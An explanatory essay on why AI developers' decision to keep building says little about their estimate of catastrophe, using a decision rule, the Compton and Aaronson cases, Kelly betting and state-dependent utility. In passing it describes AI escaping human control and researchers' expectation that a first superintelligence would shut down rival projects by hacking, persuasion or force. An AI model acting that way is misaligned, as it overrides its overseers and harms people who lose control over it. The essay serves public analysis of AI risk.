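# Why AI builders' conduct mixes risk estimates with risk appetite and expected benefits

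## What a decision to keep building depends on

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay from late 2024, points out that executives at these companies have said publicly that the technology could lead to human extinction. They fear that people could lose control of such a system, or that someone could use one to make a weapon such as an engineered virus. Researchers informally call a person's own guess at the probability of a catastrophe on that scale their p(doom), and guesses above 10% are common. Most of the people at these companies who make such guesses keep building the technology. Outsiders often treat their decision to continue as evidence about the danger, but draw opposite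 conclusions from it.

Many people conclude that the builders do not believe their own warnings. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* asks, if these people seriously think their work threatens humanity with extinction, "why not, you know, just stop?" A harsher version of this objection circulated in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Goedecke describes readers who felt that a true believer would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

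Others argue that because a catastrophe would kill the builders along with everyone else, they presumably have good grounds for thinking it unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect this objection from many readers. Their online supplement to the book includes a page on it, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, which phrases the objection as "If everyone dies, they die too." People who make this argument online usually add that the chief executives and thousands of employees have families. They also argue that the builders couldn't enjoy their wealth if they were dead.

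A simpler charge is that builders know the danger and prefer money, power and status to safety, including their own. Yudkowsky and Soares outline the cynic's case that builders assume somebody else will do it if they don't, so they might as well get rich before they die. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) questions the warnings themselves. When Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, Lennard asked whether this was more hype to draw in investment.

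Someone deciding whether to build has several factors to weigh, but each of these readings explains the conduct by only one. A little algebra shows how the factors combine.

### The decision rule

Suppose one person must choose between building and stopping. Catastrophe has the value 0. S is the value this person places on a safe world in which they did not build. V, the upside, is the value they place on success, which means building without a catastrophe.

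The person also estimates two probabilities. The risk estimate, p, is the probability of catastrophe if they build. The background risk, q, is the probability of catastrophe or death if they stop. This risk remains because rivals may build anyway, and because wars, plagues and ordinary deaths would still occur.

Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Building has an expected utility of (1 − p)V, because catastrophe contributes nothing. Stopping has (1 − q)S. A person who picks the larger of the two builds when (1 − p)V is greater than (1 − q)S, which rearranges to

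p < p\*, where p\* = 1 − (1 − q)S/V.

The quantity p\* is the person's risk limit: the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still build.

Let the safe world's value, S, be 1. Someone who thinks success would be 5% better than that world (V = 1.05), and who sees no background risk, has a limit of 1 − 1/1.05, or about 5%. If V is 1.5 instead, the limit rises to 33%. If V is 1.05 but the person believes there is a 20% chance of catastrophe even if they stop, the limit is 1 − 0.8/1.05, or about 24%. The table applies these limits to three risk estimates and adds a row that combines the higher V with the background risk.

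| Upside V | Background risk q | Risk limit p\* | Estimate of 3% | Estimate of 10% | Estimate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0 | 5% | builds | stops | stops |
| 1.5 | 0 | 33% | builds | builds | builds |
| 1.05 | 20% | 24% | builds | builds | builds |
| 1.5 | 20% | 47% | builds | builds | builds |

A person who puts the risk at 3% and a person who puts it at 20% can make the same decision if the more worried one expects greater benefits from success or more danger from rivals. Two people who both put the risk at 10% can just as easily make different decisions.

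Both patterns seem to occur in practice. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September 2026 argument, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but has stayed in his job. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and that he thinks Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The comparison is rough, because Hubinger's job is to make AI safer, whereas Coxon worked on pre-training, the stage that gives a model most of its raw ability, and the two may well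 differ on the exact odds.

In the reverse case, people with very different stated views about AI all build it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose hysterical. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, compared the technology to a microwave oven. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects these remarks, and any of the three men may have changed his mind since. But at the time they were investing in AI alongside people who talked openly about extinction, and nobody could have told from what they built who was worried.

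### Rivals, and the question "why not just stop?"

The limit can also be written as p\* = q + (1 − q)(1 − S/V), which is the background risk plus an amount that depends on the benefits. Of the 24% in the table's third row, 20 points come from the belief that catastrophe may happen anyway and only about 4 from the benefits. That person is hardly more reckless than the one with a 5% limit. They would add about 4 points of risk for the sake of the benefits, but they think catastrophe is more likely if they don't build. Someone who sees no benefit at all (V = S) will still build whenever p is lower than q, meaning whenever they think the world is safer with them in the race.

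AI leaders do defend themselves this way. Soares, posting as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, reduces their defence to two claims: they cannot stop AI development, and they can pursue it more safely than their competitors. David Krueger, an AI researcher, described a similar view in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. He thinks the chief executives are desperate because they are a few years from building something that scares them, and that they want the race defused but generally doubt it can be. According to Goedecke, the rivalry is fiercer because many researchers expect the first superintelligence to shut down every competing project, by hacking, persuasion or force. Researchers who trust their own lab therefore think that stopping would let somebody worse decide the outcome. Many of them also believe that only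 a superintelligence can keep humanity safe in the long run, which raises V as well as q.

The rule also makes sense of something that looks absurd from outside, which is an industry asking to be restrained while it races. Take a builder with V = 1.05 and a risk estimate of 10%. If rivals and other dangers put q at 20%, the limit is 24% and the builder carries on. If an enforceable agreement stopped the rivals too and brought q down to zero, the limit would fall to 5% and the same builder, with the same beliefs and the same tastes, would stop. Such a person can sincerely want everyone to stop and decline to stop alone. (An insincere one could behave identically, of course.)

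Soares objects to treating q as fixed, as this rule does, because the head of a leading AI company has some influence over what rivals and governments do and so can partly change it. Soares does not claim a confident answer on whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the next firm, but thinks anyone who takes on that job also takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. A builder who cites q to justify building but does nothing to lower it has a weaker defence than the formula alone would suggest.

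### Risk appetite and private gain

V and S measure how much a person values an outcome, which economists call utility. Utility need not rise in proportion to income or other goods. Suppose there is no background risk, and two builders agree that success would double everyone's income from $50,000 a year to $100,000 and that catastrophe would leave nothing. The bold builder values the second $50,000 as much as the first, so V is 2 and the limit is 50%. The cautious builder thinks the first $50,000 covers nearly everything that matters and that the second adds only a tenth as much value, so V is 1.1 and the limit is 9%.

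The bold builder's utility rises with income in a straight line, while the cautious builder's follows a curve that flattens out. The rule reflects risk appetite through this curvature, since the faster the curve flattens, the less a person will risk to have more. The two builders could agree on every fact about AI, both put the risk at 30%, and still make opposite choices. An outsider who learned that a builder's V was 1.1 could not tell whether the builder expected modest benefits or expected huge ones and valued them cautiously.

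Much of the disbelief about builders comes, I suspect many readers would agree, from everyday limits that are very low.

As Axios observes, almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. But a passenger who refuses a risky flight loses little by taking a later one, so V barely exceeds S and the limit is tiny. Some AI researchers apply a similar limit to AI. Fortune (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. A builder whose limit is 20 or 30% may alarm Bengio and still be sincere.

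Private benefits affect the decision in the same way as public ones. Suppose two builders each value success at 0.05 more than the safe world. For one, cures for disease account for 0.04 of that and the value of shares for 0.01. For the other, the proportions are reversed. Both will accept a risk of up to about 5% and act alike, though most people would think better of the first. Greed may well be part of the explanation, but a greedy builder's risk estimate is as hard to infer from conduct as a philanthropist's.

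A very small private gain is enough when one person's choice hardly changes the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an engineer who thinks everyone will probably die, but that one engineer more or less hardly changes the odds. If p and q are both 90%, and the salary and prestige make V just 1.01, the limit is slightly above 90% and the engineer takes the job. They think this sort of explanation is overdone as an account of most people at the labs, although they say that some do talk this way.

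Whether greed explains the companies' warnings is a separate question, and the evidence on it is better. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. People with no shares to promote evidently hold such estimates too, which is evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell products. It doesn't explain why the companies build.

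The rule also assumes that catastrophe is worth nothing to the person choosing, and a few people in the field reject that. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs replaced humanity. If someone with V = 1.05 and no background risk counts a world of AI successors as half as good as the safe human one, the highest risk they will accept rises from 5% to about 9%. If they count it as equally good, they will build however high the risk.

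### What an observer can infer

An observer who sees someone build can conclude only that the person's risk estimate, p, is below their threshold, p\*. This upper bound is useful only if the observer knows p\*. If a builder were known to expect a 5% gain and to see no background risk, building would imply a risk estimate under 5%. For a builder with the values in the table's last row, it would imply an estimate under 47%, which rules out very little. Outsiders seldom know V or q, and decision theorists have proved that choices alone do not determine a person's probabilities.

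A builder with a limit of 47% who keeps building might put the risk at 40% or at 1%. An executive's fear of rival labs and hope of curing cancer make a high estimate compatible with continuing to build, but they do not make it likely. A resignation does not reveal the person's exact estimate either, because it shows only that p is at or above their limit. Coxon's surrender of his shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, as Forlini argues, but it does not show what probability he would give.

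Which decision the observer is looking at also matters. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats the highest acceptable probability of extinction as a matter of individual judgement, but warns against applying that limit separately to each new model, because the risks accumulate. If each release carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, humanity would be more likely dead than alive after 14 releases. A company's decision to release one model therefore reveals, at most, a bound on its leaders' risk estimate for that model, and they may think the whole programme is far more dangerous.

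Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also gives an example involving family, in which a taxi driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's closest relatives. Any sane passenger would decline. If five minutes is worth its proportional share of another forty years of life, the highest acceptable risk is about one in four million. Yet Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a risk of 10⁻³⁰. Having one's family in the car is a reason to count a crash as terrible, and the rule already does that by setting catastrophe at 0. The highest acceptable risk still depends on what the passenger stands to gain. The cases also differ morally, because the driver asks the passengers first, while Altman, as Häggström notes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at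 stake.

Even the upper bound holds only for people who weigh the odds, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that many builders do. They think some have grown used to extreme risk, some are in love with a hopeful idea, and some repeat the arguments about extinction without feeling them. Inventors have misjudged dangers to themselves before. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. If AI builders are like that, their willingness to share the risk is weak evidence of its size. The fact that they would die too shows that the risk is small only if they would accept no more than a small risk, act on their estimate, and have estimated correctly.

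Yudkowsky and Soares care most about that last requirement. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, they grant that executives' incentives can tell us a little about how far to trust the executives, but write that questions about motive "don’t bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave." The danger is the same size whether talking about it is profitable or ruinous for a company. They would rather people asked the technical question of whether anyone can make an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence.

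## Arthur Compton and Scott Aaronson: limits on risk that were read as estimates

People occasionally state outright how much risk they would accept. Readers still mistook that limit for an estimate of the risk in two well-known cases, those of Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped run the American atomic bomb project, and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI.

### Compton and the burning atmosphere

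Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that in 1942 he was one of perhaps eight physicists working at Berkeley when Edward Teller came in and asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into oxygen and carbon and release energy. If that energy set off further reactions, the whole atmosphere might burn. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of Los Alamos, called this a terrible possibility and went to tell Compton, his superior. Bethe worked out whether nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it incredibly unlikely. By his account, he quickly convinced Teller, and convinced Oppenheimer when Oppenheimer returned.

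Emil Konopinski later did fuller calculations at Los Alamos. In 1946 he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the case in report LA-602, which compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which fast-moving electrons lose energy through escaping radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Wherever the three physicists were unsure of the physics, they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and the loss was still at least about 1.6 times the gain at every temperature. To reach the temperature where the margin was smallest, a bomb would have had to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air, which no bomb then under consideration could do. They ended by admitting that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and that more work was highly desirable.

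Their margin of safety was a ratio of energies, not a probability. The famous probability comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote up a conversation with Compton in 1959 for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton had a risk limit: he would have abandoned the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the earth above roughly three in a million. In her next sentence, she reports that the calculated estimate was "slightly less", and so the project continued.

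The two numbers were so close that later writers used only one of them. Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, cited the three in a million in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975 as the probability that physicists had calculated. In a note he later added to his interview, Horgan reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. This version left out the limit and made the number nine times smaller. The Guardian printed the same version in 2025, and the blog post *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) pointed out that it had turned three in one million into one in three million.

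Physicists and historians dispute much of the story. Bethe answered Dudley, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball wonders how much of Buck's interview took place at all, because many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Ball also dates Oppenheimer's visit to Compton to July 1943, a year later than Bethe remembered.

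Bethe also said that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's much better ones, and so was still worried after the war. If so, Compton had a limit but no sound estimate to compare with it, and Buck's "slightly less" can hardly be right as it stands. The estimate Buck reported is so close to the limit that it looks like the limit restated.

Bethe's earlier language was a little softer. Time quotes him telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". Whether he put the chance at zero or next to nothing, we can't infer from his work on the bomb how much risk he would have accepted, because he never thought he was running any. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave a limit but no estimate. In March 1946 he wrote to Bethe, worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew too little nuclear physics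 to estimate the risk. But he wrote that, to an outsider, any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak, which amounts to a limit of about zero.

### What Compton set against the risk

The alternative Compton had in mind was a German bomb. In Buck's account, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the decision rule, a Nazi victory lowers S, the value of the world in which the Americans stop. If stopping would have made that victory certain, and there was no other danger, a limit of three in a million implies that S was 99.9997% of V, or that Nazi rule was only three millionths as bad as the end of humanity. If stopping meant a one in ten chance of Nazi victory, the limit implies that Nazi rule was still only thirty millionths as bad.

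Someone could hold that view by counting all the generations who might live after the Nazis had gone. But it seems likelier that the figure was a way of demanding near-certainty and that nobody derived it from such a comparison. Compton's conduct also fits the comparison badly. Ball writes that Compton and Oppenheimer, fearing that German scientists were working on a bomb, decided they had no option but to press ahead while they tried to quantify the danger. They had some reason to, because if an atomic bomb could ignite the air, a German one could do it too, so stopping the American project would not have removed the risk.

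### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Aaronson was working at OpenAI in 2023 on ways to make its products safer, such as watermarks to identify AI-written text. In a blog post early that year, he defined his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe that he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that it might be as high as 0.02.

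Some readers concluded that Aaronson put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2%. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why he thought the probability was "merely" that. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had never said so, and that the number depended heavily on how one phrased the question. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, climate change or anything else, far above 2%. If one happens, he expects AI to be involved somehow, because AI will be involved in everything. But he gave around 2% for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction.

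The readers who had misread Aaronson ended up with the right number, which makes their mistake hard to see. The first 2%, his Faust parameter, is the largest risk he would accept in exchange for answers to the great questions, so it depends on how badly he wants them. The second 2% is his estimate of the actual risk, and it depends on how he expects machines and people to behave. For example, one reason he isn't more afraid is that he doubts the practical importance of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He thinks a mind that had mastered human moral philosophy would probably not devote itself to making paperclips. If someone talked him out of this, his estimate would rise but his Faust parameter would stay the same. Losing his curiosity about the great questions would lower only the Faust parameter.

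The two figures apply to different decisions. The Faust parameter sets a limit on risk for an imaginary bargain in which the answers are guaranteed. OpenAI offers no such guarantee, and the real race has other possible benefits. Aaronson gave a similar probability, "maybe even a higher one", to the AI race playing a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead with AI research, with extreme caution.

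His conclusion follows from the decision rule even without the Faust parameter. If the background risk, q, is 10%, and AI adds 2 percentage points by causing an extinction but removes 2 by preventing one, the risk with AI, p, is also 10%, and any benefit is enough to justify building. If AI removes 3 points, p falls to 9%, and building is the safer choice even for someone who expects no other benefit. (The 10% and the simple addition are illustrative, since Aaronson gave no exact figure for the other dangers.) A reader who knew only that he would accept a 2% risk and expected a 2% risk would have concluded that he was indifferent between building AI and not building it.

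Aaronson's limit is also nearly 7,000 times Compton's. If each man's limit were his estimate of the risk, Aaronson would have thought AI nearly 7,000 times as dangerous as the first atomic bomb, and nobody would infer that from the two limits.

### Can a good bet justify staking everything?

The blogger Scott Alexander, responding to Aaronson in 2023, agreed that technology is generally a great bet. But he argued that nobody should stake everything on a single bet, however good, and that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world does that. He drew on the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a repeated favourable bet.

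Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. Each bet returns 1.5 times the stake on average, so a gambler who cares only about average winnings will bet everything every time. After ten rounds, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that this gambler has 59,049 times the original sum; otherwise, the gambler has nothing. A gambler who follows the Kelly formula stakes a quarter of their money each time and finishes about 80% up after five heads and five tails.

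The usual reply is that expected utility already accounts for this caution. Someone maximising expected utility would choose exactly the Kelly stake if their utility were the logarithm of their wealth, meaning that each doubling of their money was worth the same to them. The all-in gambler looks foolish because of the assumption that the 59,049th dollar is worth as much as the first. Without that assumption the risk limit falls, as it did for the cautious builder with the flattening curve. How far it falls depends on the curve's exact shape, as the economist Charles Jones has worked out for AI.

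Taken literally, logarithmic utility implies a limit of zero rather than a low one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no prize could make up for any chance of losing everything. This would rule out even the manoeuvre with a risk of 10⁻³⁰ that Häggström would let a taxi driver attempt. Worse, the rule cannot rank the choices when stopping also carries some chance of ruin, because both are then infinitely bad. That is already the case for anyone who believes in a background risk from nuclear war or rival developers.

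The reply can miss Alexander's valid point that the Kelly gambler survives by holding back three quarters of the money, while humanity cannot keep three quarters of itself out of an extinction. Some people answer that AI research is a long series of small bets, which developers can enlarge as long as they go well. That works only if people survive each failure and can learn from it. Even then, as Häggström warns, the risks accumulate from one bet to the next. These are good reasons to set a low limit on risk and apply it to the whole series of bets. They don't affect the estimate of the risk, so Alexander could accept every probability that Aaronson gave and still object.

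### Asking builders and the public for the numbers

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, gave the name "Compton constant" to the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian report from that May, describes a paper in which he and three of his students recommend calculating it. Tegmark wants the companies building superintelligence to do this themselves and give a percentage: "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He argued that a figure several companies had agreed on would create the political will for global safety rules. His own calculation gave 90%, according to PC Gamer.

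Although Compton supplied a risk limit, the Compton constant is a risk estimate, specifically of the chance of losing control, which might or might not kill everyone. If companies published their figures, outsiders would no longer have to guess the estimate, p, from conduct, but they would still have to guess the limit, p\*. A company that announced a 10% chance of losing control and carried on would have shown that its limit was above 10%, but not whether it would stop at 11% or at 60%.

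Regulators would also need a limit on acceptable risk, preferably set before the risk is calculated. In Buck's version, Compton names his limit before he sees the calculation, so he can't raise it to fit the result. The calculation would be harder for AI. The Los Alamos physicists could work from known forces between nuclei and deliberately exaggerate whatever they were unsure of. AI companies have no comparably settled theory of how a superintelligence would behave, and each might calculate a very different constant.

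Surveys also tend to collect people's estimates of a risk but not the highest risk they would accept. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned the audience at a Harvard talk that Soares gave about his book. They asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to nearly the same question, without the assumption about companies.

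Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed, although 43% of the audience put the risk below 40%. People with very different estimates evidently supported the same general policy. But it is easy to agree that a risk deserves attention, and we can't infer from that agreement how much of the risk a person would accept.

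The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes closer. Respondents estimate the likelihood, from 0 to 100%, that AI leads to human extinction in the next decade or two, and rate how great an impact extinction would have on society. They also say whether AI progress should speed up, stay at its current rate, slow down or pause indefinitely. Their answers on likelihood and pace together give a rough bound on each person's limit. Among people who answer 10%, someone who wants to speed up will accept a risk of at least 10%, while someone who wants an indefinite pause presumably will not. To find the limit itself, researchers would also have to ask how high the probability would need to be before the person changed their answer about pace.

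## Why choices do not reveal beliefs: the bet on a sick husband

A survey can ask people for their risk limits, but someone who wants to know what a particular builder thinks usually has only the builder's conduct to go on. Even watching the builder accept and refuse many bets may not reveal the builder's risk estimate. Economists often measure beliefs by offering bets. Someone who will pay up to $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains apparently puts the chance of rain at 30%. This inference can be wrong because the same winnings may be worth more to a person in one outcome than in another, which economists call state-dependent utility.

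### The wife's bets

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in letters to Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 theory explains how to derive a person's probabilities from their choices. Tsakas (2022) retells Aumann's example in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, has left a man completely paralysed. His wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because she could spend it with him.

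Suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to her if her husband recovers, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if he does. At a price of $18, she has a 10% chance of gaining $82, with each dollar counting double, and a 90% chance of losing $18. The gain comes to 0.1 × 2 × 82 = 16.4 and the loss to 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so she buys. At $19 she would refuse. An observer who assumed a dollar was always worth the same to her would conclude that she thought her husband had an 18% chance of recovering.

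The error can be much larger. In Tsakas's own numbers, the wife will pay at most $10,000 for a policy that pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. She looks 90% sure that he will recover. But she would make the same choice if she were only 10% sure and a dollar were worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he stays paralysed.

Offering her more bets doesn't help, because expected utility depends only on the product of each outcome's probability and its value to her. Let μ(s) be her real probability for outcome s, and let u(s) be the utility of what she receives there. Now take any other set of probabilities, ν, that gives every outcome some chance, and multiply her utility in each outcome by μ(s)/ν(s). Then

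ν(s) × [μ(s)/ν(s)] × u(s) = μ(s) × u(s).

Each product is unchanged, so every bet has the same expected utility as before, and she ranks all possible bets in the same order. The table shows this for the wife whose dollar counts double.

| Chance of recovery | Value of a dollar if he recovers | Value of a dollar if he doesn't | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 0.2 and 0.9 |
| 18.2% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 and 0.9 |
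| 50% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 and 0.9 |

Someone who saw every choice she ever made could not tell which row describes her. Savage's method gives the middle row because it assumes that money is worth the same in every outcome. Savage told Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until he had something better.

Any row will predict what insurance she buys, but the choice of row matters to people who want to know what she believes. Tsakas imagines an employer who will extend the husband's contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and who relies on the wife's opinion of that chance. If the employer infers her opinion from her insurance choices, it will conclude that she believes 90% when she believes 10%. People who judge the danger of AI by watching its builders face the same problem.

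### Asking instead of watching

Economists have the same problem whenever they study choices under uncertainty. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half. Experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness, but a selfish proposer might do the same if they think the chance of acceptance equals the percentage offered. With $100 to split, offering $50 gives a 50% chance of keeping $50, or $25 on average, while offering $30 gives a 30% chance of keeping $70, or $21 on average. Manski combines two kinds of preference with three kinds of expectation, and four of the six resulting types of proposer offer half.

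Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski thinks this assumption is often wildly implausible, because ordinary people must learn the odds from the same incomplete evidence as economists, who disagree with one another.

He concludes that researchers should combine data on choices with direct questions about probabilities. Since the early 1990s, surveys have asked people to estimate their chances of losing a job, becoming a victim of crime or dying. On this view, a builder's stated p(doom), despite its faults, provides a risk estimate that conduct can't separate from risk appetite and expected benefits.

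One fault of asking people for their probabilities is that they lose nothing by answering falsely. Experimenters try to fix this with scoring rules, which pay people more the closer their stated probability is to what happens, so that honesty earns the most on average. But Tsakas (2021) points out in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that picking an answer under a scoring rule amounts to picking a bet, so the answer again depends on what money is worth to the person in each outcome as well as on what they believe. The wife whose dollar counts double would maximise her expected utility by reporting 18%.

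### Bets on the end of the world

The wife could spend her winnings if her husband stayed ill, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out is therefore worthless, even to someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain. If a ticket instead pays $100 when humanity survives, and the buyer owes the price only in that case, both that pessimist and someone who puts the risk at 1% should be willing to pay almost $100 for it.

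Decision theorists call an outcome null if a person doesn't care what they would receive in it, and they usually take this indifference to mean that the person gives the outcome no chance of happening. These tickets would therefore make a builder who expected doom look like one who had ruled it out. Many of a builder's real financial choices are uninformative for the same reason. For example, taking shares instead of an equal sum in cash on the same future date doesn't reveal how likely the builder thinks extinction is, because both would be worthless after it.

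A loan gets round part of the problem. The pessimist receives money now and repays it with interest only if the world survives. Suppose the terms are $100 now against $200 in ten years. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar in ten years is worth to the borrower today, leaving aside the risk of extinction. The expected cost of repaying is 200 × δ × (1 − p), so the borrower accepts if this is less than 100, which means if

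p > 1 − 1/(2δ).

Accepting implies a risk estimate above 29% if the person's discount factor is 0.7, but only above 17% if it is 0.6. These factors correspond to discounting the future by about 3.6% and 5.2% a year, and few observers could tell which applied to a stranger. Someone with a factor below 0.5 would take the money even if they saw no risk of extinction.

The discount factor also reflects how rich the borrower expects to be. A builder who thinks AI will make everyone wealthy within ten years may accept the bet because they won't much mind owing $200 then. Refusal is also hard to interpret. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 5% has no reason to accept a bet that costs about 7% a year, since the bank loan also goes unpaid if everyone dies.

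### Can a proxy recover the belief?

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes a way to find out what the wife believes. The husband enters a trial of a promising drug, where a coin toss decides whether he gets the drug or a placebo, and his wife isn't told which. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took. The experimenter therefore offers her bets about the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Within each set, a dollar is worth the same to her whether she wins or loses, so her bets reveal her beliefs about the drug.

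Say they show that she thinks there is an 80% chance he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. The coin toss gave him a 50% chance of getting the drug, so she must put his chance of recovery at 25%, because 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. The chance that he both gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 20%, or 5%. Since he had a 50% chance of getting the placebo, his chance of recovery with it is 5/50, or 10%. A placebo changes nothing, so 10% is also the chance of recovery she gave him before anyone mentioned a trial.

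The calculation requires both sets of bets, but nobody could settle the second set after an extinction. Tsakas handles null outcomes by excluding them, which here would mean excluding extinction, the outcome in question.

Bets can still show the minimum risk a builder must believe in. In another version of the example, the wife hears that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, but the doctor is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan. Suppose a builder similarly sees a forecast that humanity will survive, which is equally likely to come from an expert or a random number generator. If humanity survives, people can settle bets about where the forecast came from. Suppose the builder bets as though, given survival, there is a 52% chance that it came from the expert. The builder must then think survival is only 48/52, or about 92%, as likely after a random forecast as after an expert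 one. Since a random forecast carries no information, a builder who trusted the expert completely would put the risk without any forecast at about 8%, and a builder with less trust would put it higher. One who thought humanity had only a 60% chance even after the expert's forecast would put it at about 45%, but would place the same bets.

So the method can still set a lower bound on the builder's risk estimate, whereas the decision to keep building sets only an upper bound. But the method would require a builder willing to do the exercise, and that builder could also just be asked for a number.

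### Boom, doom and interest rates

Investors make long-term loans, so the bond market might contain information about what they expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting either an AI-driven boom or extinction would raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

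An earlier blog post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explains the reasoning with a standard formula, r = ρ + σg. The real interest rate is r, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying. σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time, and g is the growth rate. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. Raising expected growth by 3 points would lift it to 6%, and adding a 3% annual chance of extinction instead would lift it to about 6%.

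Chow and colleagues then used published forecasts of when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive. In their model, it either raises economic growth to 30% a year or kills everyone. The predicted 30-year real interest rate was 2.8% with no prospect of such AI and 5.9% with it. When they raised the probability that the AI, once it arrived, would kill everyone from 0 to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. An observer could therefore hardly tell from a high rate which outcome investors expected.

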